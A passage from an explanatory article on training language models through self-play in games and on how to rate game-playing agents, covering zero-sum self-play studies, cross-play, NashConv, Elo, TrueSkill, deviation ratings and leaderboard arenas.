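The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, failed. Training also requires information about how well each action turned out for the other agent, though the finished agent does not. These experiments used small or older models, so they are better evidence about the training methods than about how the strongest current models would negotiate.

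### Why language models still train on zero-sum games

Much recent self-play with language models instead uses games as practice to improve general reasoning. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models through self-play on two-player zero-sum text games and found that the gains carried over to reasoning tasks. Self-play kept improving the models, whereas training against fixed opponents failed.

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) gives three reasons for choosing zero-sum games. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to judge the model's answers. The model can generate as many games as it needs, and its opponent improves along with it. Cooperative games with a fixed scoring rule can also have the first two advantages. In a zero-sum game, however, two copies of the model cannot both raise their scores by settling on a private code or an easy routine. But their average score in self-play is always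 zero, so researchers must measure progress outside self-play.

SPIRAL used only three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. GameSmith uses language models to write more games. One model describes a game, and another programs it inside a template whose scoring code it can't change. A third model independently programs the same description, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different results. It also rejects a game if fewer than a quarter of test matches between simple programs have a winner, which avoids the shortage of useful examples that Liao and colleagues faced. The system accepted 26 of the 80 proposed games. With SPIRAL's three games and variations in rules, size and notation, the total came to 336 variants.

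Training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate Qwen3-32B, a larger model, as it played these games against itself. It then continued with its own self-play, learning from wins, draws and losses scored as 1, 0 and −1. To decide whether a result was better than expected, the program subtracted an estimate of the average result for that game and starting position,

b = (4ȳ + 4m) / 8.

Here ȳ is the average result of four other plays of the same game in the current batch, and m is a prediction based on results across all the games. If ȳ is 0.5 and m is 0.1, the estimate is 0.3, so a win counts as 0.7 better than expected. Pooling results across games helps because there are so many variants that the model plays each one only a few times. The program also adjusts for how good each position looks.

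Li and colleagues measured the average percentage of correct answers on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning:

| Model | Untrained | SPIRAL's games: after imitation | SPIRAL's games: after self-play | GameSmith: after imitation | GameSmith: after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
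| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

GameSmith's larger collection did better for every model, but most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation added 17.0 points and the model's own self-play another 2.4. Mistral-Nemo scored 53.7, well above its score with GameSmith, when it imitated the same larger model on ordinary reasoning problems instead of games.

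These results don't show that reasoning improves *because* the games are zero-sum. GameSmith's main experiments compare games, training methods and sources of data, but all the games have zero-sum payoffs. Even its negotiation games end in a win, a loss or a draw, so the players cannot both gain. Liao and colleagues did compare payoff structures within one game, and the zero-sum version did worst. But they measured negotiation, used a much weaker model and had to change the filtering rule for that version. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same games with different values of λ, then compare scores on the same reasoning tests.

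## Measuring strength when results are score vectors

Suppose agents A and B each play a two-player game with the same partners, and both sides can score points. The scores are the same in every game:

| Agent | Own score | Partner's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 13 |

A always finishes ahead of its partner and B never does, so A ranks first by win rate. But B earns more points, so B ranks first by average score.

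The right measure depends on the payoff. If a prize goes to whoever finishes ahead, A is the better player. If the points themselves are the payoff, like money earned from a trade, B is better, and its partner's 7 points don't reduce its payoff. In a two-player constant-sum game, a higher score always means a bigger lead, so the two measures can't disagree in this way. A player can still win most games by a little and lose the rest by a lot, which gives a high win rate and a poor average score.

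Total welfare, the sum of all the players' payoffs, also favours B. It suits a designer who cares about everyone in the game. But payoffs can only be added if they share a unit, and an agent can raise the total by letting others take advantage of it. For example, an agent that scored 0 while its partner scored 14 would rank above B.

Pareto efficiency doesn't require a common unit for the players' scores. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other possible outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. The result (4, 2) is not efficient if the players could have reached (6, 7). However, a deal that gives one player everything can be efficient, so this measure can't replace the scores.

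### Seats and parity

Moving first is an advantage in many games, so a fair test gives each agent every seat equally often. Three different agents can sit in six orders. Petosa and Balch used all six, but two of their three players were copies of the same program, so they played three distinct arrangements twice each.

In card games, the deal adds luck that rotating seats doesn't remove. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform run by the data-science company Kaggle, where language models play games against each other. In its two-player poker matches, the models play 100 hands from shuffled decks, then replay the same decks with seats and cards swapped, so a model that got good cards the first time faces them the second time. Even with this correction, each pair of models played 20,000 hands.

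If one agent plays against n − 1 copies of an equally strong agent, it should win 1/n of the games, with ties shared equally. Winning 40 percent is therefore a poor result with two players and a good one with three. Over about 200 three-player games, a 40 percent win rate is two standard errors above one third.

The average score expected of equal players depends on the scoring system. In Cohen-Solal's comparison of search methods, for example, three equal players would each average −33. A general-sum game has no fixed share to compare against, so the natural baseline is the score another copy of the old agent would have earned in the new agent's seat.

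A single test of one newcomer among copies of an established agent can mislead, so researchers also run the reverse:

| A alone among copies of B | B alone among copies of A | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| above parity | below parity | A is stronger |
| below parity | below parity | A and B follow different conventions |
| above parity | above parity | the game rewards being different |

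DORA and SearchBot fit the second row because, in Diplomacy, each scored less than an equal share when playing against copies of the other. An example for the third row is a game in which three players choose heads or tails and the odd one out wins. An agent that always picks heads beats two that always pick tails, and one that always picks tails beats two that always pick heads.

### Playing with strangers

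Cross-play means testing an agent with partners or opponents it did not train with. In the simplest version, a researcher trains the same program several times with different random seeds, then has agents from different runs play with or against each other.

Suppose four training runs learn the coordination game, in which both players earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two runs settle on action a and two on action b. Each agent scores 1 with its own copy, so the self-play average is 1. Only two of the six pairs of different agents match, so the cross-play average is ⅓. The gap of ⅔ comes entirely from habits that each agent shares with its copy but not with all the other agents.

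Agents trained by the same method are often similar, as MacQueen and Wright's Leduc poker strategies were, so a small gap between seeds doesn't guarantee that an agent will do well with other kinds of partner. A stronger test also includes people and agents trained by other methods.

Tests with people are the only direct way to find out whether an agent's conventions fit theirs, but how researchers pay the players can change the game. Someone paid for each point should accept a deal that earns them points even if their partner gains more, while someone paid only for finishing ahead should refuse it. Liao and colleagues paid people per point in their negotiation game, which matched the payoffs the agents had trained on.

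### What self-play scores measure

In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent's average score against its own copies is always zero, because the copies have the same expected payoff once they rotate seats and those payoffs must add up to zero. A beginner and a champion therefore get the same self-play score. In a symmetric game with n players and constant sum k, the average is k/n. In Diplomacy, where seven players share one point, it is 1/7.

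Self-play can still reveal something about the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used it to balance Werewolf, a game of hidden identities. Two werewolves secretly eliminate players at night, and by day everyone debates and votes on whom to expel. The six players on the village side include a seer, who can learn one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player.

The researchers had one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats in 500 games under each set of rules. The village won 73.4 percent of games under the standard rules, because the seer could reveal its identity and the doctor could protect it every night. After several changes, including a ban on protecting the same player twice in a row, the village won 56.7 percent. Another model might give different percentages, but the comparison helped the researchers find a loophole.

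In a general-sum game, self-play scores can rise during training because the agents have learned a private convention, like the codes in Tiny Hanabi, or because they have gained skill that carries over to play with people, as in Liao and colleagues' cooperative negotiation game.

Some arenas don't test how well a model plays team games with a different model. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of Game Arena with ten games. Two of them are for teams of two, and the same model plays both members of a team. In one, based on the board game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue and its partner guesses which words it refers to. A model that does well understands its own clues, but it might do worse when paired with another company's model.

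### Exploitability and NashConv

Researchers can also measure how much the players would gain by changing strategy. For a set of strategies s, one per player,

NashConv(s) = sum over players i of [max over x of uᵢ(x, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)],

where s₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of the other players. Each bracket is what player i could gain by switching to a best response. NashConv is zero exactly when s is a Nash equilibrium.

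With two players and a zero sum, a low value also limits how badly either player can do against a stranger. Let Row play x and Column play y, and let v be the value of the game to Row. Let M be the most Row could average against y, and m the least Row could average with x. Row could gain M − u(x, y), and Column could gain u(x, y) − m, so

NashConv = M − m = (M − v) + (v − m).

Neither bracket can be negative. The amount v − m is the exploitability of Row's strategy, or how far its guaranteed payoff falls short of the value of the game, and M − v is the exploitability of Column's. If NashConv is 0.01, neither strategy can average more than 0.01 below its side's value against any opponent. Some researchers use "exploitability" for NashConv divided by the number of players, so figures from different papers may need converting.

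The earlier version of Matching Pennies, in which Row gets 2 for a match on heads, has a value of 1/5. If both players toss fair coins, Row could average 1/2 by always playing heads, and Column could hold Row's average to 0 by always playing tails. NashConv is therefore 1/2. The exploitability is 1/5 for Row's strategy and 3/10 for Column's.

Outside two-player constant-sum games, NashConv measures only whether players would gain by changing strategy alone against their current partners. In the coordination game, it is 0 for two agents that play a and also for two that play b, even though an agent from the first pair would fail to coordinate with an agent from the second. MacQueen and Wright's vulnerability measure detects this danger.

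Choosing strategies by lowest NashConv alone can leave every player worse off. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, two defectors get −2 each and neither can gain by switching, so NashConv is 0. Two cooperators get −1 each, but each could gain 1 by defecting alone, so NashConv is 2.

### What Elo assumes

Elo, the rating system used in chess, gives each player a single number. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

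E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of about 0.76. After each game, the player's rating changes by K · (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, E is the expected score, and K sets the size of the change. With K at 20, this player gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 5.2 for a draw or 15.2 for a loss. The Bradley–Terry model, which Game Arena uses, has the same formula for expected scores but fits all the results at once, so the order of the games doesn't matter.

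Both methods discard information. A hundred draws have the same effect on a Bradley–Terry fit as fifty wins and fifty losses. A win by one point counts as much as a win by fifty. A deal that gives both players the same score counts as a draw, whether it was good or bad for them.

Cycles are also a problem. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If each pair plays the same number of games, all three get the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts an even contest for every pair.

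To use Elo with several players, researchers usually split a game into pairs. If A finishes ahead of B and B ahead of C, the game becomes three results: A beat B, A beat C and B beat C. But these results are not independent. In a kingmaking position, for instance, C may decide whether A or B finishes first.

Counting linked results as separate games makes a ranking look more certain than it is. The program that schedules matches in Game Arena counted each two-against-two game as four results, one for each pair of opponents. Plomecka and colleagues simulated the program's decisions in the word game. Of the pairs of models it ranked with at least 95 percent confidence, 1.68 percent were in the wrong order. When it counted each game once, the share fell to 0.26 percent. The published ratings also count each game once.

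### Replacements for Elo

TrueSkill, a rating system developed at Microsoft, handles games with several players or teams. It represents each player's skill as a normal distribution whose spread measures uncertainty. It assumes that a player's performance in a game equals skill plus random noise, that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and that players or teams who perform better finish higher. After a game, it adjusts the skill estimates to fit the finishing order.

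The size of the scores doesn't affect TrueSkill ratings. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a competition between language-model agents, gives TrueSkill ratings and win rates for four games, including a three-player repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, a three-way tie affects the ratings in the same way whether all the players cooperated throughout or all defected.

Equilibrium-based ratings start from a larger game in which each player chooses which agent to enter. The payoffs are the agents' average scores against each other. Nash averaging takes the most evenly spread Nash equilibrium of this game and rates each agent by its average payoff against opponents drawn from it. Because identical agents share their weight in the equilibrium, entering extra copies of an agent doesn't change the ratings. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, call this property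 clone invariance. It matters for leaderboards because a developer could otherwise raise one agent's rating by entering many copies of an opponent it beats.

Nash averaging applies only to two-player zero-sum games. In other games, different equilibria can give different ratings, and finding one may be too hard. Marris and colleagues use coarse correlated equilibria instead, which linear programming can find. Their deviation rating for an agent x entered by player i is

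rᵢ(x) = average of uᵢ(x, others' play) − average of uᵢ(actual play),

where both averages are over a distribution σ of joint play. The rating is what player i would gain by always entering x while the others continued as before. It can't be above zero, because σ is an equilibrium.

The algorithm chooses σ to make the largest of these gains as small as possible. It then fixes the ratings of the agents whose gains can't go any lower and repeats the process for the rest. Several distributions may satisfy these conditions, but they all give the same ratings.

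Suppose a tournament of the coordination game has two agents, one that always plays a and one that always plays b. If σ chooses (a, a) half the time and (b, b) half the time, the players always match and each averages 1. A player that always entered a instead would match half the time and average ½. The rating of a is therefore ½ − 1 = −½, and the rating of b is the same.

No other distribution can make the larger of the two ratings lower. Whatever the other player does, exactly one of a and b would match it, so the average payoffs from always entering a and always entering b add up to 1. The players' average payoff can't exceed 1, so the two ratings add up to at least 1 − 2 = −1, and at least one must be −½ or higher.

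Now suppose someone enters a copy of a. The table gives the ratings for a and b, with the average score taken over all entries, including the agent itself:

| Measure | a, before | b, before | a, after | b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | ½ | ½ | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| Elo, with the higher score winning | equal | equal | equal | equal |
| Deviation rating | −½ | −½ | −½ | −½ |

The average score now favours *a*, although only the number of entries has changed. Elo treats every game as a draw because both players always get the same score, so it can't distinguish a successful match from a failed one. The deviation ratings stay the same because σ can split the weight on *a* between the original and its copy.

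Clone-invariant ratings still have problems. An agent that tosses a coin between a and b would also get −½, although it is the only one of these agents that averages ½ with every partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gets a rating of 0 and cooperating gets −1, because defecting is always better for the player who does it. A designer who wants agents that produce good results for everyone would need another measure.

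The method also needs an average result for every combination of agents. Thirty-nine agents can fill eight seats in more than five trillion ways, or about 260 million if seat order doesn't matter. Arenas with many players therefore have to simplify the game before applying the method.

Voting methods treat each comparison between two agents as a ballot. Copeland's method scores an agent by the number of rivals it beats more often than it loses to. Ranked Pairs accepts the most decisive comparisons first and skips any that would create a cycle. Some voting rules are also clone invariant, meaning that adding copies of an agent does not change the result for the others. However, the ballots record only which agent did better, not by how much.

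### What language-model arenas reward

The ten-game version of Game Arena combines very different games by recording each result as a win, draw or loss. It fits a single Bradley–Terry rating to 147,015 games between 39 models, with each type of game contributing equally. Most pairs of models play each other in both seats.

One of the games, Bargaining, is much like Deal or No Deal, and both players score zero if they fail to agree. If the higher score counts as the win, a deal worth 6 to one player and 7 to the other is a loss for the first, while a failed negotiation is a draw. The first player would therefore get a better leaderboard rating by refusing the deal, even though accepting it is worth 6 points more in the game.

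In 22 games of Bargaining between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude won 2, GPT won 8 and 12 were draws. That record can't show how many draws were fair deals and how many were failures.

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) uses a similar rule in a suite of 22 social games. In each pair of opponents, the one with the higher score wins. The paper leaves four cooperation and coordination games out of the Elo ratings and reports win rates for them instead. Every model plays every role against other models, so an agent can't gain by agreeing with an opposing copy of itself. In the hidden-role games, though, one model still fills every seat on a team.

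He et al. found that GPT-5-mini accepted 81 percent of bargaining offers that gave it less than half, which they count as a weakness. Accepting such offers is a weakness if the aim is to finish ahead, or if refusing would bring a better offer. But a player who wants points and expects no better offer should accept.

### Does the method change the ranking?

Poker gives the clearest example of a reversal, even though it is zero-sum. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ranked ten models by chips won and also recorded how often each model won its matches. The table shows four of the models, with chips measured in big blinds.

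| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Rank by chips | Opponents beaten in most matches, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.6 | 1 | 9 |
| o3 | 29.7 | 2 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 27.1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 10 | 2 |

Grok 4 ranked third by chips, although it won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents. It beat weaker models heavily, for example winning 90 percent of its matches against GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini lost by far the most chips, yet it won 65 percent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished two places higher. Chips are the right measure for a cash game, but matches won would matter more in a knockout tournament.

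In Werewolf, by contrast, every method ranked the models in the same order. The main rating also comes from an artificial game. One player chooses a role, such as seer or werewolf, and two others each choose a model to play it. The model players compete for the higher win rate in that role, while the role player tries to make the difference as large as possible. A correlated equilibrium of this game gives more weight to roles in which the models' win rates differ more.

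This rating, Elo, Copeland's method and Ranked Pairs put the eight models in the same order after 31,472 games. The full results contained no cycles, but random samples of only 1,000 games contained about two on average. A cycle in a small tournament may therefore be noise, and complicated ratings may add little when one model is consistently better than the next.

The agreement has limits, because all these methods are based on which team won. The artificial game also averages each model's results over all its teammates, so it can't show whether two models work especially well together. In a separate analysis, the researchers replaced one member of a team at a time and compared the teams' win rates. Adding Gemini 3 Pro Preview raised the win rate in every role, whichever model it replaced, but the effect of adding Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on the role and the model it replaced.

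Plomecka and colleagues tried six other rules for combining results across their ten games, including average win rate and average rank. Depending on the rule, 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models changed order, and individual models moved by up to five places. The same four models took the top four places under all but one of the rules. But all these rules start from wins, draws and losses, so the comparison doesn't test whether scoring Bargaining by points would change the ranking.

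The choice of games can matter much more. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first overall and in chess, but last of 39 in Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game of completing squares. In He and colleagues' suite, Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three games. A single rating can't describe such uneven abilities, and it partly depends on which opponents a model happens to meet.

Plomecka and colleagues showed this by removing each model from their results and simulating its return. The simulated scheduler quickly stopped scheduling one-sided match-ups and used most of its games on close ones. The top three models returned with ratings 61 to 71 points lower, although their simulated strength in each game had not changed.

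*M3-BENCH* (2026) analyses what agents do, the reasons they give and what they tell each other, as well as the result, in games where players' interests partly conflict. Such measures can help explain a result, but they may not be reliable signs of strength. In Werewolf, for example, the models all scored close to the maximum on a standard measure of voting success. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that players tended to vote with the group to avoid suspicion, even when they had worked out who the werewolves were.
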